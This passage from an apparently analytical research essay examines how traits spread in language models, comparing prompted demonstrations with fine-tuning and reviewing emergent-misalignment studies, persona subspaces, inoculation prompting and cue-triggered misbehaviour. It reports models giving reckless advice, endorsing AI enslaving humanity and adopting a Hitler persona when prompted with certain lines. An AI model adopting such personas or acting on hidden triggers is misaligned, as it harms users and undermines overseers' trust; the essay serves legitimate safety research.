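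Prompts that mix two topics would provide a further check. A reckless answer about travel is evidence against a rule limited to money, so adding travel questions should lower $\gamma_{\text{narrow}}$ and leave $\gamma_{\text{broad}}$ roughly unchanged. If the fitted values didn't change in this way, the terms would only describe two curves, not two hypotheses. Traits with a plausible intermediate hypothesis, such as recklessness about anything practical, would need a third term and test questions that fall under the intermediate hypothesis but not the narrow one.

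A good fit would only describe the prompts used to fit the equation. To make a forecast, the experimenter could fit the equation to prompts with up to 16 demonstrations and predict both rates at 64. A harder test would be to estimate $\gamma_{\text{narrow}} - \gamma_{\text{broad}}$ from several other traits and use it to predict the rates for a new one. That difference measures how strongly a shared topic among the demonstrations shifts the model toward the narrow trait, which may depend more on the model and the prompt format than on the trait. The difference between the priors probably depends on the trait, so the experimenter would still have to estimate it for each new trait.

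## Checking forecasts against prompted models

With the invented priors and 20 topics used earlier, eight demonstrations of reckless financial answers should make a model reckless on other topics 81% of the time if it ignores the shared topic, 31% if it counts the topic once, and 5% if it counts the topic eight times. Liu and colleagues measured 30.6% in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the match with the 31% forecast is luck because the priors were invented. The study's control conditions are more useful because they test the assumptions behind the forecasts.

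### The same answers in two formats

Liu and colleagues drew ten separate sets of eight reckless answers about money and ten more about extreme sports. They put each set into a prompt in two formats. In the demonstration format, each answer followed its original question, and the prompt ended with a new question and an open space for the assistant's reply. In the document format, the same answers appeared word for word and in the same order, but without their questions and presented as excerpts to consult. In each format, they placed each set before each of the 64 test questions once, which gave 640 answers per format and subject.

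| | Demonstrations | Documents | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 points (20 to 41) |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 points (22 to 42) |

The gap was positive for all ten sets in both subjects, but in finance it ranged from 11 to 41 points, so testing only one set could badly mislead a forecaster. On the 35 strictly unrelated questions, the rates were 28.6% and 1.1% for finance and 31.4% and 1.4% for sports. Human raters who did not know the format found about the same difference. The gap also appeared in four different layouts on 35 new questions.

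The agreement between finance and sports does not extend to medicine. In a smaller experiment with one set of examples per subject, 40.0% of coherent answers were misaligned after the finance demonstrations and 27.0% after the sports ones, but only 4.7% after demonstrations of bad medical advice. A forecast for medicine based on the finance result would have been far too high.

The team gave no separate rate for money questions after the finance demonstrations, so none of these figures measures breadth. Breadth was about 0.3 if that in-domain rate was close to 100%, and about 0.5 if it was 60%.

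### What makes the answers spread

Liu and colleagues tested which feature of the format mattered by presenting one set of finance answers in eight ways and collecting 128 responses to each.

| Presentation of the eight answers | Misaligned |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Documents without a heading | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as bad examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
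| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in that manner | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same request | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout made almost no difference by itself. Misalignment depended on whether the prompt presented the example answers as behaviour to continue. The request to continue did not cause misalignment on its own, since none of the 70 answers in each subject was misaligned when careful advice of matching length replaced the reckless advice. With the reckless advice, 54.3% of answers in each subject were misaligned. In the finance experiment, a description of a misaligned persona with no examples produced misaligned answers 68.8% of the time.

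The team also tested real chat histories, in which the reckless answers appeared either as the assistant's own earlier turns or as the output of a tool (a program the assistant had called). Half of the prompts also included the request to continue.

| | Assistant turns | Assistant turns, with request | Tool output | Tool output, with request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0% | 44.8% |
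| Gemini, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0% | 35.2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 1.9% |

When the request was included, Gemini continued the behaviour regardless of its source, but Grok continued it only when it came from assistant turns. The difference between sources for Grok was large, but it narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the test questions came from only seven groups.

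The first column is the most surprising, because finance demonstrations written as text in a single message had made Gemini misaligned 53 to 58% of the time on these same 35 questions. Such answers had almost no effect as real assistant turns, although the earlier derivation from the size principle predicted broader generalization from a chat than from a list of worked examples. Gemini may have hardly adopted the trait at all, in which case the derivation about breadth remains untested. Either way, the experiment with stated sampling proposed earlier should use worked examples, because chat turns would have too small an effect on Gemini for the notes to change.

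### Models that did not respond

Most of the other models changed little with the finance demonstrations. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time, compared with 0% for documents. Kimi K2.5 showed almost no difference for finance, though false factual claims produced a gap of 6 points. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in either format, but that screening test had only 32 answers per condition and could have missed a true rate as high as 9%. Open-weight Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent gap even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent.

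A model that ignores these demonstrations may still respond to others. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) found that several leading models abandoned a harmful course of action shown in their history unless instructed to be consistent, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro often continued it without that instruction. In Li and colleagues' experiment, eight demonstrations of evil answers gave four open-weight models an average "evil" score of 17 out of 100. Those demonstrations covered different subjects, and this variety might explain the difference from the finance result, as the size principle predicts for prompts. Their severity might also explain it, since the answers were openly evil and not just reckless.

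### Which hypotheses could have predicted the gap

A forecaster whose list contained only topics, from "reckless about money" to "reckless about everything", would make the same forecast for both formats because they contain the same answers. The forecaster would therefore fail to predict the 30-point gap between them.

A forecaster can express the difference by including the speaker in the list of candidates. The list could then contain both "the assistant is reckless" and "whoever wrote the excerpts is reckless, and the assistant is not". The second candidate also fits the documents well, and it predicts ordinary answers to the test questions. Speaker was one of the five respects in the bird-name table, so a forecaster who followed that procedure would have had both candidates in advance.

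Training experiments also suggest that the speaker matters. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), models trained on stories behaved like the characters who most resembled an assistant. A prompting experiment could test this by varying the documents' stated author. Recklessness should spread more from excerpts attributed to another AI assistant than from the same excerpts attributed to a gambler. The size of any effect will probably depend on the model, since *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) reports that GPT and Gemini changed their reading of vague instructions depending on who gave them, while Claude hardly did.

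But the speaker list fails to predict the results from real chat histories. The assistant's own earlier turns should be the best evidence about it, yet they had almost no effect without a request. A candidate that describes the situation, such as "the user wants this text continued in the same vein", would fit both that result and the demonstrations. However, the list is fixed in advance to prevent such additions after the results are known, so this candidate would earn credit only if it predicted the result of a new experiment.

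A forecaster can also base the list on data about people. In *Beyond Demographics*, Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues (2024) sorted 64 controversial beliefs into nine clusters, using the answers of 564 Americans. They then gave a model one person's demographic details and one of that person's opinions, and asked it to predict the others. On a scale from −3 to 3, GPT-3.5's average error was 1.70 with the demographic details alone. Adding an opinion from the same cluster reduced the error to 1.34, while adding one from another cluster left it at 1.67. Human clusters therefore predicted roughly where a single opinion would spread. In other models, copying the stated rating may explain part of the result, since it would work well for related beliefs and badly for unrelated ones. Llama 3.1's error, for example, rose from 1.91 to 2.16 when the opinion came from another cluster.

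### The odds against strong sampling

Under strong sampling, a topic shared by the examples is powerful evidence for a narrow generalization. In *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019) calculate that learning that dogs and wolves share an unfamiliar property favours "the dog family" (36 species) over "all mammals" (5,000) by 19,837 to 1.

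For the finance demonstrations, the calculation can run backwards from the observed rate to the prior that would explain it. If Gemini was reckless about money nearly every time, breadth was about 0.3, and the posterior odds of the broad disposition against the narrow rule were 3 to 7. Multiplying these odds by the evidence for the narrow rule gives the prior odds that the broad disposition must have had. With 20 equally common topics, the results are:

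| Treatment of the shared topic | Evidence for the narrow rule | Prior odds needed for the broad disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored (weak sampling) | 1 to 1 | 0.43 to 1 |
| Counted once | 20 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Mixed sampling, θ = 0.2 | 280,000 to 1 | 120,000 to 1 |
| Counted eight times (strong sampling) | 26 billion to 1 | 11 billion to 1 |

Odds of 11 billion to one are hard to believe, because the training text must describe many people who are careless with money but sensible about everything else. A lower in-domain rate would require even higher odds. So Gemini either ignores the shared topic, counts it about once, or does not weigh these hypotheses at all.

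One result looks like a weak form of the size principle. In a test with a single series of finance examples, the misalignment rate was about 40% with two, four or eight demonstrations, then fell to 27% with 16 and 8% with 64. Under mixed sampling, a θ of about 0.002 would produce the fall from 40% to 8%. But refusals also rose in the longer prompts, and Liu and colleagues note that the particular examples or the length of the prompt could be responsible. Measuring the rate separately for money questions would help distinguish these explanations. After 64 demonstrations, answers about money should still be reckless if the model had inferred the narrow rule, but careful again if it had stopped following the demonstrations altogether.

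### Where the format enters Bayes' rule

The document format might lower the prior of every reckless hypothesis, reduce the weight of each answer as evidence about the assistant, or change the sampling assumption. These possibilities predict different patterns:

| Effect of the document format | Money questions | Other questions | Adding more documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower prior for recklessness | Less reckless | Less reckless | The rate catches up with demonstrations after a delay |
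| Less weight on each answer | Less reckless | Less reckless | The rate falls further behind, or never rises |
| Shared topic counts for more | Still reckless | Less reckless | Breadth keeps falling |

People do respond to a change in the sampling assumption. Hayes and colleagues showed 184 people the same sets of three animals but told them different stories about how the animals were chosen. One group read that someone had deliberately picked them to illustrate the variety of living things with a property. The other read that a student had opened a book at random pages. The random group rated it more likely that a whole category shared the property (5.23 out of 7, compared with 4.33), and the difference came mainly from sets of similar animals. The team reinforced each story with matching filler questions, which may explain why the stories had an effect when the fruit story of Navarro and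 colleagues had not. The first group's instructions also go beyond random strong sampling, since someone illustrating variety would be unlikely to choose three rodents unless only rodents had the property.

The best evidence against the sampling explanation in language models is a retrieval experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which a search system supplied a mixture of reckless and careful documents. When the prompt presented these as evidence, Gemini gave unsafe answers to only 1.0% of finance questions and 2.6% of sports questions. Gemini had apparently not learned even the narrow rule from the documents. The careful documents may have helped keep these rates low, so the test needs repeating with reckless documents alone.

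Testing several prompt lengths is necessary to tell whether a difference comes from the prior or from the weight of each example. Finance documents produced no misaligned answers at any length from 2 to 64 examples, whereas two demonstrations produced about 40%. This suggests that each document is very weak evidence, but a large enough drop in the prior could also explain the zeros. The strength of each demonstration can't be estimated from these results either, because the rate had already leveled off at two examples.

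An experimenter could use the belief-dynamics equation of Bigelow and colleagues to test whether the format acts on the prior or on the evidence, because the equation separates the two. This would require fitting it to each format, using shorter prompts and a model that responds gradually. A change in $b$ alone would mean that the format acts on the prior, and a change in $\gamma$ would mean that it acts on the evidence. Steering could help by raising the document curve above its floor, provided the same steering is applied to both formats.

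Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, raise a further possibility. They measured how probable a model considered each answer to a question before and after an outside source proposed one of them. If $q$ and $p$ are the probabilities before and after, $v$ is the proposed answer and $y$ is an alternative, their equation is

$$\log \frac{p(v)}{p(y)} = w \log \frac{q(v)}{q(y)} + \phi$$

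Here $\phi$ is the effect of the evidence and $w$ is the weight the model gives to its prior. An ideal Bayesian has $w = 1$. In arithmetic problems, nine models had weights between 0.20 and 0.65, and the weight was larger when a user stated the value than when a tool reported it. A format could therefore change how much the model relies on its prior without changing the prior itself. To check this for traits, an experimenter would need several traits with different starting rates, because one trait is not enough to separate $w$ from $\phi$.

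### Following the context or inferring a trait

A rival account is that the model simply continues what it reads, without inferring anything about the assistant's character. Nikita Afonin and colleagues studied the effect in prompts and explain it as a conflict between safety and following the context. They found that instructing the model to prioritize the context made the effect stronger.

The best evidence for this account is the effect of the request to continue. A user's request is not evidence about the assistant's character, so trait inference predicts no change, yet the request raised the rate for documents from 0% to 68%. Instructions could also remove the effect. When Liu and colleagues wrote user messages that pressed Gemini to continue the reckless pattern, 40 to 56% of its answers were misaligned. When a higher-priority message marked the material as untrusted evidence, none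 of the 105 answers in each condition were misaligned. Grok's results fit less well, since it refused to continue the same pattern when it came from a tool, so an account based on context needs at least a rule about whose behaviour counts.

Other studies show that a model's earlier answers affect its later ones even when it isn't asked to use them. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, fixed a model's answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured how its answer to another question on the same subject changed. The first answer shifted the second in all 22 open-weight models. In one of them, changing only the system prompt reversed the direction of the shift. Framing can therefore change the direction of an influence as well as its size, and a method that gives each demonstration a single positive number for its strength would miss such a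 reversal.

Simple carryover should weaken when the subject changes, but a broad disposition should not. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) measured how often refusal, sycophancy and factual error persisted from one answer to the next. It added the probability that a behaviour continues to the probability that its absence continues. This sum equals 1 if the previous answer makes no difference, and it averaged 1.31 in conversations that stayed on similar topics. The carryover largely disappeared when the topics were shuffled. The finance effect barely shrank without the related questions, which favours trait inference over simple carryover.

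The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a model may refuse two similar questions even if neither answer influences the other. When Simhi and colleagues held the question fixed in Llama 3.1 8B and varied only the previous answer, the sums for their two refusal datasets were about 1.17 and 1.05, compared with averages of almost 1.6 across models in the main experiment. The effect of shuffling the topics may therefore come more from making neighbouring questions less similar than from removing any influence of one answer on the next.

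Context following also doesn't determine how broadly a model generalizes. If a model continues the pattern in eight reckless finance answers, its answer to a question about loneliness still depends on how broadly it interprets the pattern. So a forecast for a prompted model needs to estimate both the probability that the model adopts the behaviour and how broad the behaviour will be if it does. Format seems to affect mainly the probability. The request to continue may affect both, because it included keeping the attitude behind the answers as well as their style, which favoured the broad reading.

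Only the retrieval experiment allows an estimate of both quantities, and the estimates are rough. When asked to follow the documents, Gemini gave unsafe answers to 18.8% of finance questions and misaligned answers to 2.7% of the 64 general questions, for a breadth of about 0.15. Also counting incoherent answers would raise the breadth to about 0.7. For sports, the rates were 54.5% and 50%, for a breadth of about 0.92, but the 50% rate comes from only 22 answers.

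Experimenters could also test the forecast by changing the order of the examples. Simhi and colleagues found that the most recent answer had the most influence. An experimenter could mix six reckless finance answers with two careful ones and place the careful pair either first or last. The position should hardly matter if the model treats the answers as interchangeable evidence about a trait. If it continues whatever it has just read, the careful pair should reduce the recklessness far more when it comes last. Models show some order effects even on coin flips, so only a large difference would support context following.

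## Checking forecasts against fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning usually uses hundreds or thousands of examples instead of eight, and an optimizer repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to make the training answers more probable. A forecast for a fine-tuned model has to account for both differences. The optimizer does not work from a list of hypotheses, so only experiments can show whether its results resemble Bayesian updating.

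### The same data in the prompt and in the weights

Suppose red circles and red squares are called "dax" and blue squares are called "wug". A learner that follows the simplest rule, colour, will call a blue circle "wug". A learner that compares the blue circle with each known example will be undecided, because it is as similar to the red circle, a "dax", as to the blue square, a "wug".

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, tested small networks on an abstract version of this problem. Networks trained on the examples always followed the rule, while networks given them only in the prompt split evenly between the two labels. A language model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule when given the examples in the prompt, and smaller language models did so less. The difference between training and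 prompting may therefore be smaller in today's models, but the experiment was an early sign that a forecast for prompting might not hold for fine-tuning.

The contrast is different for facts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) taught Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash about invented celebrities, always giving the name before the description. After fine-tuning, the model almost never picked the right name when given only the description. It was nearly always right when the same sentences were in its prompt. Prompting also worked better than fine-tuning for drawing conclusions from pairs of statements, though it helped little with categories that had only one fact in the data.

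Fine-tuning generalizes facts more narrowly than prompting does, but the experiments below suggest that it generalizes traits more broadly. One possible reason is that using a fact in reverse requires a connection that training never built, whereas a trait may only require a shift in a tendency that already affects every answer. Whether or not that is the reason, a forecaster shouldn't use results about facts to predict how broadly a trait will generalize.

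### Insecure code and its controls

The experiment that started the field is also the best-known test of breadth. Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. They presented the paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, at a 2025 conference and later published it in *Nature*.

*人工知能* (2026), Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the *Nature* paper, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, while the original model rarely did. The earlier illustration assumed an in-domain rate of 80%, so its estimates of breadth, about 0.25 on the selected questions and under 0.1 on the pre-registered ones, were roughly right.

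The model's answers included the view that AI should enslave humanity. This fits a hypothesis about intent much better than a forecast based only on topics, which might have predicted bad code and perhaps careless work elsewhere.

Betley's team tested the role of intent with two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Neither control made the models broadly misaligned on the standard questions. The educational control is more important, because a forecast based only on the answers would have been the same for it as for the original insecure dataset.

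The rate of misaligned answers also depended on who appeared to be speaking. The team repeated the experiment on a pre-trained model that had not been trained as an assistant. After training on insecure code, 58% of its answers were misaligned when the chat format labelled its turns "Assistant", but only 6% were when the label was "User_2". After training on secure code, the rate was below 3% under either label. Insecure code from an anonymous user may just suggest a poor programmer, whereas an assistant that gives it to a trusting user looks more sinister. But the labels could also have changed how the model interpreted the test questions.

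### Does the number of examples matter?

Misalignment grew with the size of the dataset, but extra passes through the same data did not increase it. A Bayesian would expect this, since a repeated example is no new evidence. In training, however, repeats can still have an effect by lowering the training loss, which measures how improbable the training answers are under the model. In most of the runs that Zhang and colleagues examined, misalignment rose as this loss fell. The two findings are compatible if extra passes mainly help the model memorize individual answers, though that is a guess.

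To test the earlier forecast that breadth would stay the same, an experimenter would need the in-domain and out-of-domain misalignment rates at each dataset size, because the misalignment rate can rise without breadth increasing.

The speed of learning is harder to reconcile with Bayes' rule. Suppose a careful assistant writes insecure code unasked 5% of the time and a malicious one 90% of the time. Each example of insecure code then multiplies the odds of malice by 18, so five examples would make malice more likely than not, even from a prior of one in a million. But Betley and colleagues found that misalignment emerged gradually during training. The optimizer evidently learns much less from each example than an ideal learner would, so a forecaster can use the likelihoods to predict the direction of a change but not how many examples it will take.

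### Political views from economics answers

Safety training complicates any experiment with harmful data because it may suppress the behaviour the experimenter wants to measure. Political opinions make a cleaner test. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions. All the answers were factually defensible, written in dry academic prose, and stayed on topic.

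They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set. A judge model scored the political lean of the fine-tuned models' answers on ten other political subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, and eight everyday ones, such as food and holidays. The right-leaning data moved answers on most subjects to the right, and the left-leaning data moved them to the left by a similar average amount (0.19 and 0.17 on the judge's scale). Answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely moved. A multiple-choice version of the test, which used no judge, showed the same pattern.

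Fine-tuning on data that wasn't openly political also produced political shifts. Answers to 62 practical business questions produced about three-quarters of the effect, and 50 answers about workplace policy produced about 90% of the leftward effect. The shifts were smaller in the open model Gemma 3, and on an outside opinion survey they were only a few hundredths of a point.

A forecaster who knew how opinions cluster in people could have predicted the direction of most of these changes. But a model trained on a classical-music snob's answers moved right on some subjects and left on the environment, a mix that fits a professor better than a typical conservative. The model trained on right-leaning economics engaged with claims about race and intelligence phrased in academic language, but resisted conspiracy theories. "An academic with right-wing views on economics" would have been a better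 guess at its persona than "a conservative".

A forecast based on a list of personas who might give the training answers would miss some side effects. For example, models trained on politically right-leaning answers became more likely to turn right at a fork in the road, stir clockwise and choose starboard over port. Conservatives presumably have no such habits. The simplest explanation is that training strengthened an association with the word "right", which spread from its political meaning to its directional one.

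The style of training text can also change a model's broader behavior, even when the content is accurate. Graham and colleagues rewrote accurate food-safety advice in the style of a wellness magazine, with talk of purity and contamination. The model fine-tuned on this advice became much more receptive to alternative medicine and pushed back less against users' delusions. Its answers to the neutral questions also shifted, by about half as much, so part of the effect was probably a general change of style.

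### A broader effect from the weights than from the prompt

The same experiment compared fine-tuning with prompting. Graham and colleagues put five of the economics answers in the original model's system prompt as examples of how it had responded before and should respond now. On new economics questions, the prompted model shifted nearly as far as the fine-tuned one. On other subjects, it usually shifted in the same direction, but not as far. With the right-leaning examples, it hardly shifted on most other subjects.

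Breadth was therefore smaller for the prompt, as the size principle had predicted for training that scores only the answers.

The gap could also arise because the prompt held only five examples, while the fine-tuning data held 200. Graham and colleagues attribute part of it to safety training, which may hold back extreme answers more in a prompted model than in a fine-tuned one. A fairer test would put all 200 examples in the prompt and compare the two methods at equal in-domain shifts.

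Prompting and fine-tuning differ more sharply for insecure code. Neither Betley's team nor Graham and colleagues could reproduce broad misalignment by putting the code in a prompt. Reckless financial advice did have this effect in Gemini's prompts, so the failure may be specific to the data or the models. A prompted preview was much more accurate for a model fine-tuned to claim consciousness. The preview showed the associated opinions 27% of the time, compared with 32% after fine-tuning, while a prompt that only described the persona produced them 82% of the time.

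### Safety from one kind of refusal

Good behaviour can also spread. Del Pinal and colleagues trained Mistral models on safe answers about only harassment or only illegal acts. Before this training, more than 90% of the model's answers to harmful requests were unsafe. Even the least successful of these narrowly trained versions gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often on a general safety test.

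The models became safer even on categories they were not trained on. The team had removed every harassment example that also involved weapons, and every illegal-acts example that also involved misinformation, so overlap between categories doesn't explain the improvement.

A simple rule such as "refuse harmful requests" could produce all of this in a model with no ethical character. Del Pinal and colleagues therefore asked the models whether they endorsed 360 statements about ethics. Models trained on consequentialist answers agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with duty-based ones, and training on duty-based answers had the opposite effect. A refusal rule alone would not produce that difference. The evidence for the other two outlooks was weaker, because the original model already agreed with virtue ethics and the models trained to defer to humans gave less clear results.

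A forecaster can use the safety score to check whether the fine-tuned model learned only to refuse to help with harassment or something broader, and the ethics questionnaire to check whether it learned a general reluctance to cause harm or a particular moral outlook.

### Evidence about an author or a side effect of training

All these results are consistent with both explanations introduced at the start. The inference account holds that the model revises its estimate of who wrote the training answers, while the accumulation account holds that broad generalization is a by-product of optimization. According to Nature Asia's English press release on the insecure-code paper, it is still unclear how the behaviour spreads.

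Nadaf lists three points on which the accounts should disagree:

- whether the link between the narrow lesson and the broad behaviour exists before training starts;
- whether the behaviour still spreads when the model cannot use its representation of the author;
- whether a fixed amount of bad data has more or less effect when it covers more subjects.

The disagreement over the link is less clear-cut than the others. If some weights are used for both the narrow task and unrelated behaviour, that was presumably already true before training on the task, so the accumulation account is also compatible with a link that predates fine-tuning.

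Nadaf tested all three points on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. To find a representation of the author, Nadaf had the model read the same response twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that described the speaker as careful. The difference in internal activity therefore reflected only the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this separately for medicine, finance, sport and code, and kept the four most important directions in each domain, out of 5,120 dimensions.

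These four small subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, where 1 means identical. That is 657 times the overlap of random subspaces, though random subspaces hardly overlap in such a large space. Subspaces for writing style, which Nadaf extracted in the same way, overlapped one another even more (0.801). The core shared by the four domains overlapped the style core by only 0.182, which is better evidence for a distinct persona.

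### Removing the persona during training

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while deleting the persona subspace from its internal activity at every step. In a separate test, Nadaf added the subspace to the original model without fine-tuning.

| Condition | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
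| Random subspace of the same size removed | 27.5% |
| Persona subspace added to the original model, highest usable strength | 45.4% |

This is strong evidence that the subspace can cause misalignment, especially since Nadaf defined it before any misaligned model existed. Adding a random direction of equal strength had no effect. Removing the persona subspace after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so the rest may have other causes. Blocking weight updates along the same directions, instead of removing those directions from the model's activations, made almost no difference (26.6% compared with 26.7%).

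The removal result is weaker evidence about breadth than it seems, because the fine-tuned model's score for the bad behaviour on its own topic also fell, from 0.902 to 0.000. The model had not learned the bad behaviour at all, even as a narrow rule, so its breadth is undefined. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the ability to represent a bad character, but did not run the test that would show whether it had.

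### The first step of training

To see whether the link existed at the start, Nadaf calculated how strongly the first weight update would push the model towards misaligned answers on 75 groups of questions. Nadaf measured this push as the change in a margin, the difference in log-probability between a misaligned answer and an aligned one to the same question.

In 69% of the groups, an update on insecure code pushed more towards misaligned answers than an update on the same code with an educational request. The inference account predicts this, because only the implied intent differed. But the difference was just 7% or so of the push the two datasets shared. An update on harmless chat pushed slightly more towards misaligned answers than insecure code did, and scrambled insecure code pushed more still.

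The first update also predicted how far the margin would move on each group of questions over the next 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. These correlations mostly reflect which questions' margins move easily under any training, since training on the educational data also raised the margin.

The models' actual answers did not show the effect of intent. Nadaf collected 400 answers from each fine-tuned model. Between 1.8% and 5.2% were misaligned after training on insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the educational version. The original model gave no misaligned answers. If anything, this reverses the GPT-4o result that defines emergent misalignment. A forecast that the innocent request would prevent misalignment was wrong for this model.

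### Spreading the same amount of bad data

If training only accumulates side effects, dividing a fixed amount of bad data among several subjects might dilute those effects. But variety should strengthen the inference if the model is inferring what kind of author wrote the data, because someone who gives bad advice on four subjects is unlikely to have a problem with only one. The earlier weak-sampling calculation predicts only a small increase.

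Nadaf compared mixtures of one, two and four subjects, each totaling about 230,000 tokens. The four-subject mixture raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128 nats (units of natural logarithm), while an equally varied mixture of harmless data raised it by 115. Combining four separately trained models without further training raised it by 116. The interaction between the subjects therefore added about 13 nats, a real effect but far below the 44 nats that Nadaf had set in advance as meaningful.

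The sign of the interaction depends on the measure. Fine-tuning also made the aligned answers more probable. When Nadaf accounted for this, the four-subject mixture scored 9 nats below the combined models, but still 6 nats above the harmless mixture. In two-subject mixtures, finance and sport reinforced each other, but neither pair that included code showed an interaction.

In the judged answers, the four-subject model was misaligned 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for the single-subject models, a difference that chance could explain. A model trained on just code and finance reached 41.0%. The harmless four-subject mixture produced only 1.0%, so the bad content clearly mattered, but the effect of variety is uncertain. This evidence supports little more than a forecast that training on more subjects makes misalignment slightly broader.

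### What the personas have in common, and what happens to them

Nadaf concludes that the results favour the inference account, along with a general drift from training. That seems fair for this model, but the evidence comes from one model, one size and one method of fine-tuning. The study's three misaligned models, which other researchers had trained on medical, financial and sports advice, moved in nearly the same internal direction. However, all three datasets consist of advice, and in another model Li and colleagues found almost no similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code.

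*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looks for components that misaligned models share, rather than directions. Three of the five highest-scoring attention heads (components that pass information between words) recurred in every misaligned model it examined. This suggests that the models partly share a mechanism, but the same heads might matter for many other behaviours.

Some evidence also conflicts with the picture of a model choosing among fixed personas. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different characters. GPT-4o gave one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The characters' answers to repeated questions also became less consistent in all four model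 families. Much of this inconsistency also appeared after training on secure code, but insecure code made it worse.

Bayes' rule changes only the weights of the hypotheses, which here are personas. If fine-tuning also makes the personas cruder, a forecaster who correctly predicts "malicious assistant" may still be wrong about how that assistant behaves, because the fine-tuned model no longer has the original version of that character.

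### Explaining the behaviour away

Stating a reason for the bad behaviour tests the inference account more directly. With the earlier invented numbers, a malicious assistant writes unrequested insecure code 90% of the time and a careful one 5% of the time, so seeing such code multiplies the odds of malice by 18. If the user asks for insecure code to teach a class, a careful assistant might comply 95% of the time. The factor then drops to 0.90/0.95, slightly below 1, so the code is no longer evidence of malice. This is explaining away, in which learning of one sufficient cause makes another less probable.

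The educational dataset applied this idea through the users' requests. Inoculation prompting is a more general version. The developer adds to the training prompts a statement that makes the bad behaviour expected, then leaves it out when the model is in use. *Conditional misalignment* cites a 75 to 90% reduction in emergent misalignment when Anthropic used the method in reinforcement learning.

Nadaf's measurement of the first update is consistent with this. A framing that made the bad behaviour unsurprising weakened the push towards misaligned answers, while scrambled text of the same length weakened it only about a tenth as much. Nadaf did not check whether the difference lasted to the end of training.

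Even a malicious reason for the demonstrated behavior can limit how broadly the trait generalizes. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment*, every insecure-code example came with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The prompt gives the model an explanation for the code that applies only when the prompt is present, even though it also seems to invite the model to learn the trait. Without a system prompt, the finished model's misalignment was much reduced.

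### Misalignment that waits for a cue

If an instruction used in training explains away a model's bad behaviour, the model should behave badly again when it gets that instruction. The Hitler dataset described earlier shows this. Without inoculation, the trained models gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers to prompts in the dataset's distinctive format. After training with the added line "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", nine of ten models almost never did so without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time when the line was added back.

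The inference account explains the other cues less well. The Hitler persona also returned at substantial rates under "When roleplaying, be funny!" and under "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the training line. Models that had learned insecure code with the "evil assistant" prompt gave misaligned answers under "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". If the models had understood the training line as a reason for the behaviour, its opposite should have suppressed that behaviour. They seem to have learned partly from the line's wording and position. With a different inoculation line for the same dataset, only prompts very close to the line used in training still triggered the behaviour, so the amount of leakage is hard to predict.

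Even the educational control produced some misalignment in GPT-4.1. Models trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the questions included text about preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers in either case. GPT-4o showed hardly any such effect.

Mixing in good data also produces conditional behaviour. When GPT-4o was trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful chat, it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate was 25.0% when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string. With 20% insecure code, the rate with that prompt was still 22.3%. When training on 10,000 good answers came after the insecure code instead of alongside it, the rate with that prompt was only 0.4%.

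These mixtures of good and bad behaviour fit a Bayesian forecast if its hypotheses include ones that depend on the situation. Good answers in ordinary chat count against "malicious everywhere" but not against "malicious when the request looks like code". The trigger was narrow, but when it was present the misbehaviour extended to subjects unrelated to programming.

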